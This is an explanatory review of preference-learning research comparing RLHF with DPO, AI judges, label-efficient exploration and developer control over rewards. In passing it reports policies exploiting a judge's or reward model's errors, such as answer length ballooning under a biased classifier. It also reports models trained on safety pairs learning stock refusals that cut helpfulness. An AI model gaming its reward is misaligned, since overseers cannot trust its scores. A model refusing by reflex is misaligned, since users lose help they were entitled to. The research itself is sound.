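The experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 4,000 demonstrations, half written for adults and half for children. Another language model compared the trained models' answers with the original model's. Leaving out ties, supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations won 79.0% of comparisons. Adding PARED raised this to 85.8%. Adding DPO instead, with the demonstrations as the chosen answers and the policy's own answers as the rejected ones, raised it to 82.0%. The margins of error for PARED and DPO overlap.

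Retraining the classifier was essential in this setup. The first classifier tended to score longer answers higher. When the researchers did not retrain it, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, compared with an average of 532 in the demonstrations, and the win rate was only 58.1%. Because the reward uses named features, they could trace the problem to the weight on length.

PARED's advantage over a simpler AI reward is less certain. PARED takes its helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a Gemma model, and a developer could train on their average instead. For Qwen, the average did worse than PARED after fine-tuning, at 73.8%. For a small Gemma policy, it did better, at 75.9% against PARED's 61.8%.

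GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, although the paper's title suggests that humans did. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can extract a reward from another model's answers. The method has not been tested with human demonstrations, which would vary more in style and quality.

### PrivacyAlign and a judge that reads human annotations

Human annotations can help an AI judge directly, without first being used to train a reward model. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on AI agents that send messages for a user and may reveal private details from emails, calendars or stored memories. They collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people on 1,350 pairs of agent responses. Annotators marked which responses leaked sensitive information or omitted something the task needed, chose the better response and explained why.

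The researchers used two rewards, both based on comparing pairs of the policy's new responses. For the first, they trained a reward model on the preferences and leak labels, then used it to score new responses without any annotations. For the second, they used a language model without further training and gave it what people had written about two earlier responses to the same prompt.

The table shows the share of responses that were "clean", meaning that they neither leaked sensitive information nor omitted anything important.

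| Policy | Before training | With the trained reward model | With the judge that reads annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The judge was a frozen copy of the same model as the policy, so the gains did not come from a stronger model. They depended on the annotations, since the policy got worse when an untrained model served as the reward without them.

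For Nemotron, the two rewards reduced leaks almost equally, to about 28% of responses, but omissions rose from 53.4% to 62.4% with the trained reward model and fell slightly, to 51.2%, with the judge. The reward model had not been trained on the omission labels, which were too rare to train on reliably, or on the written explanations. The experiment therefore shows that a judge can use details that a reward model's training leaves out, but not that reading annotations works better than training on the same information.

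The judge also needs annotations for every training prompt, whereas a trained reward model can score responses to prompts that no one has annotated.

### What an AI judge inherits

Replacing human labels with a capable AI judge often moves the human feedback to an earlier stage, because most AI assistants that developers use as judges learned from human demonstrations or preferences. Yasunaga and colleagues make this point about synthetic data from aligned models, which may depend on uncounted human annotations. Judges vary in how much they depend on human feedback. The basic version of Constitutional AI used a pre-trained model with a few worked examples as its judge, while the version that reasoned before judging used a model trained with RLHF.

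The main argument for trusting AI judges is that they agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In Lee and colleagues' summarization test, the AI matched the human choice on 78% of pairs, compared with 73% to 77% agreement between people in earlier research. But the test used only pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident, which were probably easier. On dialogue, the AI with the best prompts matched human choices 69.1% of the time for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. A small reward model trained on human labels did better on helpfulness, at 76.0%, and equally well on harmlessness.

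Privacy is a clearer exception. Tamber and colleagues labeled 60 responses themselves and measured agreement with those labels using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. On leaks, their annotators' majority vote scored 0.62, while four AI judges averaged 0.45 without annotations. Showing the judges what people had written about the other response in the pair raised their average to 0.54. But the sample is small, a majority vote is a higher standard than one person's opinion, and the best judge, GPT-5.5, scored 0.59 without annotations, close to the human majority.

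Human labelers and an AI judge may make different errors even when their agreement rates match. Random human errors partly cancel out, but a single AI judge tends to repeat the same mistake, which the policy can learn to exploit. For example, Bharadwaj and colleagues found a preference for flattering answers in language models but not in people.

Some biases in AI labels are easy to correct. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, PaLM 2 Large still chose the same position in 18% of pairs, and the smallest PaLM 2 model did so in 56%. Averaging the results from both orders cancels much of this position bias, so SALMON and PrivacyAlign also average them. This does not correct a bias toward length or flattery, which favors the same answer in either position. Lee and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may amplify such biases, and they recommend carefully trained human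 experts as the standard in fields such as medicine, law and employment.

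## How much preference data does each approach need for the same result?

There is no fixed ratio between the number of comparisons DPO needs and the number RLHF needs for the same result. With unlimited comparisons, the better method depends on what the policy and the reward model can represent. With limited comparisons, a separate reward model tends to learn more from the same labels, although the proofs cover only very simple tasks. The largest measured savings come from collecting labels during training, on answers the current policy has just generated. The method that saves the most also uses a reward model.

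### Unlimited comparisons

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, begin with an idealized developer who has unlimited comparisons and can train every network perfectly, so any difference in results must come from what the networks can represent. A reward model is adequate if some setting of its parameters gives the true scores, and a policy is adequate if some setting gives the best policy under the RLHF objective. A network with no such setting is misspecified, meaning it is too weak for the task. The analysis assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and it rates each policy by its average true score minus the KL penalty.

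| | Adequate reward model | Reward model too weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Adequate policy** | RLHF and DPO do equally well | DPO does as well or better |
| **Policy too weak** | RLHF does as well or better | Either can do better |

When both networks are adequate, both methods find the best policy, as DPO's derivation promises.

When the reward model is expressive enough but the policy is not, RLHF still learns the true scores and then finds the best policy the network can represent. DPO trains the policy to predict people's choices, and the policy that predicts them best may earn a lower score. Online DPO, which generates new pairs during training, does not always do better. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which it ends at the same inferior policy as ordinary DPO, even with a carefully designed way of sampling answers.

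When the reward model is too weak but the policy model is not, RLHF trains the policy toward the wrong scores. DPO doesn't use those scores, so it still finds the best policy.

When the reward model and the policy are both too weak, whether RLHF or DPO does better depends on the task, unless the two models can represent exactly the same scores. In that case, RLHF and DPO tie again because they make the same error. Online DPO can then beat both because it fits the policy's current answers, while the other two fit answers from the reference model.

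Developers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Shi and colleagues still argue that the policy is more likely to be the weak point, because DPO requires it to learn something harder than the reward scores alone.

They tested the four cases on GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters, using an existing harmlessness model's scores as the true scores. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. RLHF did better than online DPO with the weakened policy, but worse with the weakened reward model. It also did worse when both were weakened, which they attribute to a particularly weak reward model. Even when the policy and reward model were both adequate, RLHF did better once they multiplied the true scores by a larger number. The two methods have the same best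 policy in that case, but online DPO's loss approximates the RLHF objective less well as scores grow.

A weak policy trained with DPO can end up worse than it started. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove this with a single prompt that has three possible answers. The true scores are 2 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, and the reference model gives each answer a third of the probability. The policy has only one parameter, $\theta$:

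$$\pi_\theta(A)=\frac{e^{\theta}}{Z},\qquad \pi_\theta(B)=\frac{e^{-\theta}}{Z},\qquad \pi_\theta(C)=\frac{1}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Raising $\theta$ favors A at B's expense, and lowering it does the reverse.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, and people prefer A in 73% of them. With $\beta$ at 1, DPO reproduces this figure by raising $\theta$ to 1, which makes B, the best answer, much less likely. In RLHF, an adequate reward model learns all three scores from the same comparisons, because unlimited data include plenty of even the rare pairs with B. The policy then does best with $\theta$ close to −1.

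| | A (score 2) | B (score 3) | C (score 1) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| After DPO | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| After RLHF | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

The mix of pairs causes this failure, not noise, so more data of the same kind would not fix it. If most comparisons were between A and B, DPO would lower $\theta$ and make B more likely. RLHF with accurate scores cannot reduce the average score in this way, because it can always leave the policy unchanged.

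Gopalan and colleagues also propose a fix, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training answer. These numbers can absorb the part of the true scores that the policy cannot represent, so fitting the labels no longer distorts the policy. A penalty stops them from absorbing anything the policy could have learned. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The original model answered 25.4% correctly, the DPO version 27.1% and the AuxDPO version 39.3%. When they trained on part of MMLU-Pro instead, the gap was smaller, with DPO scoring 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. The gains suggest that misspecification hurts DPO in real models too, though the extra numbers may help for other reasons. The experiment compared AuxDPO only with DPO and two of its variants, so it does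 not show whether AuxDPO matches RLHF.

The four cases also help explain why early comparisons disagreed. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO beat PPO, but Shi and colleagues point out that the reward model in that test was small and briefly trained. In 2024, Xu and colleagues reported in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that a carefully tuned PPO consistently beat DPO. Ivison and colleagues found in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that PPO could beat DPO when it had a good reward model. Also in 2024, Tang and colleagues found that online methods beat offline ones, which they attributed to on-policy data. Those experiments used models that are now outdated, and later work has focused on explaining the gap.

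### Why scores can be easier to learn than a policy

Reward models often have the same architecture as the policy and start from the same checkpoint, in which case RLHF has no obvious theoretical advantage. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy, regardless of the number of comparisons, if the two networks can represent the same scores and training is perfect. With a reference model, the proof also requires an adequate policy. All of a reward model's information about people's preferences comes from the labels, and new answers from the policy add none. Methods with a reward model still usually do better in practice.

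The researchers trained small models from the Pythia family to summarize Reddit posts. They used the DPO loss throughout, so the results could not come from a difference in training algorithm. They trained one policy directly on human comparisons. For the second, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, used it to score 25 new summaries of each post, and trained the policy on pairs made of the best and worst. When GPT-4o judged the summaries, the second policy's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and this advantage hardly changed as the researchers reduced the number of human comparisons. Training on pairs chosen by the reward model also improved a policy that had already been through ordinary DPO.

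Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the new summaries barely helped, so the advantage did not come from the quantity of new pairs. The procedure still improved a DPO policy when every answer in the original comparisons came from one model, so it did not depend on training the reward model on a wide variety of writing.

The remaining explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Networks often learn simple functions from fewer examples, so a reward model may need fewer labels to learn a good scoring rule than a policy needs to learn to write well. RLHF then searches only among policies that are best under some simple scoring rule, whereas DPO searches among all policies.

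The policy's extra burden comes from writing one token at a time. Suppose an answer has an opening and an ending, and only the ending matters, with a score of 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. A reward model has to learn only that. The policy chooses the opening first, so it must also learn where each opening leads. Say the reference model reaches a good ending 90% of the time after opening A and 10% of the time after opening B. With $\beta$ at 1, the best policy multiplies each opening's probability by the average of $e^{\text{score}}$ over its endings, before rescaling:

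$$A:\; 0.9\,e+0.1=2.55,\qquad B:\; 0.1\,e+0.9=1.17$$

It must therefore make A about 2.2 times as likely relative to B, even though the opening doesn't directly affect the score. DPO has to learn adjustments like this throughout an answer, and they depend on the reference model's tendencies as well as people's preferences. RLHF makes these adjustments during the reinforcement-learning stage, which needs computation but no further labels.

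Swamy and colleagues tested this explanation by making summaries about as easy to write as to judge. When they limited summaries to two words, the reward model's advantage shrank to about one point. The advantage disappeared when they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score based on the words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. Computing this score requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. They also found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as one of the same size, which fits the view that judging summaries is simple. All of this evidence comes from summarization with small models, and the researchers say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

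### What theory predicts for limited data

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compared the two methods mathematically for a fixed number of comparisons, $n$. In their simplified setting, an answer's score is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features, and the policy has $d_P$ adjustable weights. How far each method's average true score falls short of the best possible depends mainly on

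$$\text{RLHF: }\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\qquad\qquad \text{DPO: }\frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

These expressions leave out constants and a further term for the effect of the KL penalty. If both methods have 4,096 weights and $\beta$ is 0.1, the expressions give 0.20 for RLHF and 0.41 for DPO with 100,000 comparisons, and 0.06 and 0.04 with a million. The two values are equal at $d/\beta^2$, or about 410,000 comparisons, and DPO's is lower beyond that. The missing constants could move this point a long way, and the DPO result holds only once $n$ is large enough, so the calculation shows a tendency and does not predict a real training run.

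A developer can also adjust $\beta$ to the amount of data. With the best choice, DPO's term becomes $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which has the same form as RLHF's, so only the numbers of weights matter. If the reward needs a tenth as many weights as the policy, RLHF needs about a tenth as many comparisons. But if the reward model cannot represent the true scores, RLHF has an additional error that more data cannot remove, while DPO can shrink the corresponding error by lowering $\beta$ as the data grow. This agrees with the weak-reward-model case above.

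Shi and colleagues show that RLHF can have an advantage even when the two methods have equally many weights. In their task, an answer consists of two tokens, and each token contributes to the score through $d$ features. For the first token, only $k$ of the $d$ features matter. A reward model can exploit this by looking for a few important features. A DPO policy also has to account for the second token that is likely to follow, as in the example of openings and endings, and this can make nearly all the features matter. The average squared error in the predicted score differences is then of the order of

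$$\text{reward model: }\frac{k\log d}{n}\qquad\qquad \text{DPO: }\frac{d}{n}$$

Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters commonly have internal layers of width $d=4{,}096$. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that an effective reward model can rely on only 4.2% to 7.5% of its features, which would put $k$ between 172 and 307. The natural logarithm of 4,096 is 8.32, so $k\log d$ is between about 1,430 and 2,560. Dividing $d$ by these figures gives the ratio of data requirements. By this measure, DPO would need 2.9 times as many comparisons for the same error at the lower percentage and 1.6 times as many at the higher one. The reward model's advantage would vanish if more than about 12% of the features mattered.

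The formula ignores constants, which matter a lot when the ratio is this small. For example, using base-2 logarithms changes only the constant but reduces the ratios to 2.0 and 1.1. The theorem also covers only the two-token task, with the second token's weights already known. Shi and colleagues expect the same effect for longer answers but have not proved it.

Two further conditions make the theorem hard to apply to real training. The proof that DPO cannot do better than $d/n$ requires on the order of $d^2$ comparisons, or about 17 million here, while InstructGPT had at most 1.2 million pairs. To reach $k\log d/n$, training the reward model requires searching through combinations of features, which is impractical at this size. A method that runs in reasonable time guarantees only $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. With more than about 12,000 comparisons, that guarantee is weaker than DPO's $d/n$, though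 the method might do better than its guarantee. The theorem gives a reason why reward models can need less data, but the 1.6 to 2.9 range cannot be used to estimate how many labels a developer would save.

Their experiment with small datasets is more direct. They used between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset that records which answer is better and, separately, which is safer. For each kind of label, they trained one copy of GPT-2 Large as a reward model and another with DPO, then compared the reward model's scores with DPO's implicit rewards. As they reduced the number of comparisons, the reward model outperformed DPO on both kinds of label, even though every model fitted at least 85% of its training pairs. They did not train a policy with the reward model, so the experiment supports the claim about the first half of RLHF but does not test the second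 half.

Methods that skip the reward model can use preference data efficiently in some settings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) describes an algorithm that works backward from the last step of a task, finding the best action at each step. To do this, it has a person compare two batches of attempts and pick the one with the higher average quality. The number of comparisons it needs is similar to the number of trials that ordinary reinforcement learning needs when the rewards are known. But the bound on the number of comparisons grows with the cube of the number of possible actions. For a language model choosing among 50,000 tokens, that factor alone is more than $10^{14}$. The algorithm also requires the labeler to always pick the better batch, but people judging text sometimes pick the worse one.

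### Collecting labels during training

The theories above mostly concern how much each method can learn from a fixed set of labels. A developer can also change which answers receive labels. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2026) reports the largest reduction in labels needed from doing this. The researchers started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been through supervised fine-tuning. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science, and collected one comparison per prompt in batches of 64. All four algorithms they compared use a reward model.

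| Algorithm | Answers that receive labels | When the policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Two random answers from the original model | After all the labels are in |
| Periodic RLHF | Two random answers from the latest policy | After every 25,600 labels, with full retraining |
| Online RLHF | Two random answers from the current policy | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed exploration | The two answers whose comparison should teach the reward model most | After every 64 labels |

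In online RLHF, the policy was known to improve for a while and then collapse. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive number, an "affirmative nudge", to the training signal for each answer. The signal is normally the predicted probability that the answer beats its rival, minus one half. If the prediction is 60%, the signal is +0.10 for the likely winner and −0.10 for the likely loser. A nudge of 0.02 would change these to +0.12 and −0.08, so training would encourage good answers slightly more than it discourages bad ones. Without the nudge, the researchers had to stop training early or lower the learning rate, and both gave worse policies.

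Information-directed exploration also chooses which pair of answers to label. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt. The reward model has 100 small additional networks, which increase the number of parameters by less than 5%. Each network predicts which answer in a pair would win, and the algorithm requests a label for the pair on which these predictions vary most. In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The answers "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." mean the same thing, so a choice between them would give the reward model almost no information. A choice between "positive" and "Neutral" would be more useful.

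With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a human label costs $0.67. At that price, the labels would cost about $13,400 instead of $134,000. The other two algorithms also did much better than offline RLHF.

The paper also projects a 1,000-fold saving, with a million labels doing the work of a billion. This figure is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted a curve to each algorithm's win rate,

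$$w(n)=1-0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are fitted numbers. Both curves approach 100%, but the one for exploration does so faster, so the projected saving grows with the amount of data. To reach a billion labels, the offline curve has to hold at 5,000 times the number of prompts in the experiment.

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human feedback, simulated all the human labelers in this study. It is far larger than the Gemma model, so its preferences were not trivially easy to learn. But the simulated choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, as the trained reward models assume, while real choices include the inconsistencies and disagreements described earlier. The simulator also judged the final policies, so a policy would have scored higher for learning the simulator's quirks. With human labelers, collecting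 20,000 labels would take more than 300 rounds, and training would have to wait for each round to finish.

### Separating fresh data from the reward model

The tenfold saving comes from several changes, only some of which depend on a reward model. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy online without a reward model, and their best version beat offline RLHF but fell well short of online RLHF.

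| | Labels on the original model's answers | Labels on the current policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| **No reward model** | Not tested | Better than offline RLHF |
| **Reward model** | Offline RLHF | Online RLHF, the best of the three tested |

Comparing the two algorithms in the bottom row shows the benefit of fresh data, since both have a reward model, and comparing the two in the right-hand column shows the benefit of the reward model, since both get fresh labels. Fresh data mattered more in this experiment, because removing the reward model from online RLHF hurt results less than going back to old answers did. The researchers did not run ordinary DPO, so the experiment does not show how many labels DPO would need to match offline RLHF.

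The reward model probably helps because it lets the policy learn from unlabeled pairs. After each batch of 64 labels, online RLHF updates the policy on the labeled pairs and on 64 more pairs that the reward model picks from the same prompts. It then takes 64 new prompts and picks two pairs for each. The policy therefore learns from 256 pairs for every 64 labels, whereas without a reward model it would have only the 64 labeled pairs.

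Fresh data consists of new answers and new labels, and only the labels require human work. In the summarization experiment by Swamy and colleagues, the policy wrote new answers and a reward model trained on the old labels scored them, so people supplied no new labels. This alone added 10 to 12 points. A developer who has already paid for a preference dataset can therefore improve results further by training a reward model on it and using that model to score new answers. New labels should add to this gain, because they correct the reward model on the kinds of answers the policy now writes.

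### Choosing which comparisons to label

Some methods try to reduce the number of labels needed while still training the policy with a DPO-style loss. ActiveDPO, from a 2026 paper of that name by Lin and colleagues, tries to do this with active learning, in which the algorithm chooses which examples to label. Asghari and colleagues cite it among several papers that made direct updates without a reward model look promising. They report that none of the direct approaches they tried was competitive, but do not say whether they tried ActiveDPO.

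*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) keeps the DPO loss for the policy but also trains an ensemble of reward models alongside it. The policy generates 20 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picks the best one. If the picks are widely split, the algorithm requests a label; if they mostly agree, the ensemble labels a pair itself.

The algorithm measures disagreement by the entropy of the votes, $-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$, where $p_j$ is the share of votes for answer $j$. If all ten members of an ensemble choose the same answer, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two answers, it is 0.69, and if each chooses a different answer, it is 2.30. For each batch, the algorithm sets a new cut-off at the point that best separates high-disagreement prompts from low-disagreement ones. The policy trains on both the requested labels and the ensemble's predicted labels, but the ensemble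 trains only on the requested ones, because training on its own predictions would reinforce its mistakes.

The table compares AERO with online DPO, which requests a label for every pair, and with SEA, an earlier method that also uses an ensemble. Each cell gives the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, and the number of labels requested.

| Policy | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
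| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.9%, 64,000 labels | 14.2%, 45,300 labels | 15.3%, 31,500 labels |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.8%, 64,000 labels | 11.5%, 45,300 labels | 11.7%, 27,300 labels |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.5%, 38,400 labels | 44.4%, 27,300 labels | 44.4%, 18,300 labels |

AERO used less than half as many labels as online DPO and 30% to 40% fewer than SEA. For the two Llama models, its win rates are too close to SEA's to show a difference in quality, and the 8-billion-parameter result comes from a single run. When Singhal and colleagues labeled the same share of prompts but chose the prompts at random, the policy did worse, so the reduction in labels depends on choosing the right prompts.

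This saving is smaller than Google DeepMind's tenfold figure, but the two have different baselines. AERO is compared with online DPO, which already collects labels on the current policy's answers, while the tenfold figure is relative to offline RLHF. AERO's labels also came from a reward model that always labels the same pair the same way. Human labelers are less consistent, and an ensemble's predictions may differ on a prompt because people disagree about it. AERO discards pairs for which the ensemble predicts a nearly even preference, but its developers have not tested this filter on human labels.

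A poor rule for choosing comparisons can waste labels. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) examines methods that favor answers whose scores are uncertain but might be high. In its example, answer A has a score of 1, and answers B and C have scores of 0. How B and C compare with A is uncertain, so the algorithm makes the policy favor both B and C. It then draws two answers from that policy and requests a label comparing them. The two are usually B and C, so the label gives no information about A. If scores can range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, there is at least a 16% chance that the policy stays far from the best one for about 11,000 rounds.

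Information-directed exploration avoids this mismatch because it measures uncertainty about the same pair it sends for labeling. Li and Yan propose comparing an answer from the latest policy with one from the previous policy. They prove that the losses from poor choices then no longer grow exponentially as $\beta$ shrinks, but their proof covers only a fixed list of answers to a single prompt.

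## What control is lost without a reward model?

Control here means a developer's ability to specify what training rewards, to inspect and adjust it, and to stop training at the right point. A separate reward model helps because the developer has it before training the policy and can run it on any answer. DPO gives up much of this control, though a developer can recover a good part of it by training a reward model on the same preference pairs and using it only for measurement. This usually takes little computation because, as *Beyond RLHF* notes, a small network on top of a frozen language model is often enough. Methods based on written principles let people read and edit the principles, but the effects of an edit are hard to predict.

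| Task | Separate reward model | DPO | Written principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the reward before training the policy | Score answers of known quality | Check the labels; the implicit reward appears only with training | Read the text and try it in a model's prompt |
| Rebalance objectives | Change the weights and repeat reinforcement learning | Change the mix of pairs and retrain | Edit the text, generate new data and retrain |
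| Change beta | Repeat reinforcement learning | Retrain, or approximate the change at run time | Often no equivalent setting |
| Rank candidate answers at run time | Score each answer | Use the implicit reward, which takes two models | Have a language model judge them against the text |
| Label new prompts | Score new answers | Use the implicit reward, which is often less accurate | Generate or judge answers with the text in context |
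| Reuse with another policy | Works best with a close relative | Reuse the pairs, which may be out of date | Reuse the text |

### Testing a reward model before using it

Developers test a reward model by checking whether it scores good answers above bad ones. The test is useful only if its results predict how good the policy will be after training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder test and measures how well it predicts this.

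The test has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. Most come with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. Another group of questions, such as naming a color of the rainbow, has several correct answers. A reward model should score every correct answer to these questions above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one correct answer to another.

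In a test of 113 reward models on best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of several answers, a Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard benchmarks. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the answers it picked was 0.87.

The test was much worse at predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tülu model with PPO against 17 reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models with test scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO version, and the best of these policies did slightly better. The test was therefore useful for identifying poor reward models but not for choosing the best of the decent ones.

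Some reward models with high test scores produced poor policies. This was clearest when the reward model started from Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tülu model, although both descend from the same pre-trained model. It also happened when the reward model was trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good test score is necessary but not sufficient for successful RLHF.

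Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the differences between scores. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the value in most of these experiments, a reward model that scores the better of two answers 0.01 higher raises that answer's relative odds by a factor of $e^{0.2}$, or 1.2. A reward model that scores it 0.2 higher raises them by a factor of 55. Both models would rank the pair correctly, but the first would barely change the policy.

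The original RewardBench was a worse guide. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results when used to train language models.

With DPO, the developer can test only the labels before training the policy. But testing the finished policy is more informative than testing its reward, and Lambert points out that DPO lets developers try out changes to the data quickly. For a small model, the lack of earlier tests may therefore lead to only a few extra training runs, but it matters more when each run is expensive.

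### Reweighting helpfulness and safety

Developers often want to change the balance between two goals. If they have a separate score for each, they can combine them in a weighted sum, as in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026):

$$\text{total}=w_H\,h+w_S\,s$$

where $h$ and $s$ are an answer's helpfulness and safety scores and $w_H$ and $w_S$ are their weights.

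Suppose a user asks how much painkiller to take for a severe toothache. Answer A gives an exact dose with few warnings. Answer B gives general advice and recommends asking a pharmacist.

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Answer B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

If the reference model gives each answer a 50% chance and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy gives A a 79% chance with the first set of weights and a 20% chance with the second. To change the weights, the developer has to repeat the reinforcement learning but needs no new labels. Only the size of the weights relative to $\beta$ matters, so doubling both weights has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

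The weights are misleading if the scores have different scales. If the safety model scored these answers 4 and 9 instead of 0.4 and 0.9, B would win even with the first set of weights, by 3.05 to 1.83. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) therefore standardizes each reward before weighting it. On a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised a measure of the range and quality of the available trade-offs from 0.848 to 0.874.

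The same method, LambdaMix, also lets developers change the balance between objectives after training. It trains small add-on networks, called adapters, on separate rewards and then mixes the adapters in the desired proportions. Giving an objective more weight generally raised its score, though not at every setting.

A developer can also set a limit instead of a weight. The earlier method Safe RLHF, as described in *MidPO* (2025), trains separate reward models for helpfulness and safety and treats safety as a constraint. Training raises the weight on safety when the policy breaks the limit and lowers it when the policy is well within the limit.

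In DPO, the balance between helpfulness and safety comes from the preference data. If annotators gave one overall judgement per pair, they decided how much weight to give safety, and changing that requires new labels. Developers who have separate helpfulness and safety labels usually mix the two sets of pairs and adjust their proportions or their weights in the loss. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling* reports that models trained this way often learn a shortcut from the safety pairs, giving stock refusals that make them much less helpful. One variant, multi-objective DPO, adjusts for safety while training on the helpfulness pairs, but it uses a safety reward model.

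### Changing beta and deciding when to stop

Changing $\beta$ requires no new labels with either method. In RLHF, the developer keeps the reward model and repeats the reinforcement learning. In DPO, the developer retrains on the same pairs, which usually takes less compute.

Without a reward model, the developer can monitor less during training. Reinforcement learning generates new answers throughout, so the developer can track their average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model, then keep the version that best balances the two. DPO computes its loss only on a fixed set of preference pairs. It has no explicit KL penalty, and *Beyond RLHF* warns that the policy can start giving answers that the reference model would never give. To check for this, the developer has to generate answers separately and have a person or an automated judge evaluate them. A reward model could evaluate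 them, but its score becomes unreliable once the policy exploits its errors.

A developer can also approximate a different $\beta$ after training. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) derives the method from the formula for the best policy. If $\pi_\beta$ is the best policy for the original $\beta$, the best policy for $\beta/\lambda$ is

$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

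In the earlier example with two possible answers, the reference model gave answer A a 20% chance, and the best policy with $\beta$ at 1 gave it about 40%. Setting $\lambda$ to 2 raises that chance to 65%, exactly what training with $\beta$ at 0.5 would give. Values of $\lambda$ below 1 move the policy back toward the reference model.

The formula is exact for whole answers, but a language model has to apply it one token at a time, which makes the result an approximation. The technique also requires running both models. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025), which uses it with a DPO-trained model, reports that it doubles generation time and memory. It is therefore most useful for finding a good value of $\beta$ before a final training run.

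### Ranking answers and labeling new prompts

A reward model can improve a system's answers without any change to the policy. The system generates several answers and shows the user the one with the highest score. A developer can switch to a different reward model immediately, but generating 16 answers takes about 16 times as much computation as generating one.

A DPO-trained model can rank answers by its implicit reward, which is computed from the probabilities of both the policy and the reference model. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared the implicit reward with separate reward models trained on the same data. The two were about equally accurate on new pairs from the training dataset. On pairs from other datasets, the separate reward model did better in more than 90% of experiments. The implicit reward's accuracy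 was 3% lower on average and 7% lower in the worst case.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to the implicit reward's greater sensitivity to wording. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which largely reflects the answer's meaning. The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. If training makes an answer more likely to begin with "Yes", "Absolutely" may become less likely even though it means the same thing, because the probabilities of all possible first words must add up to 1.

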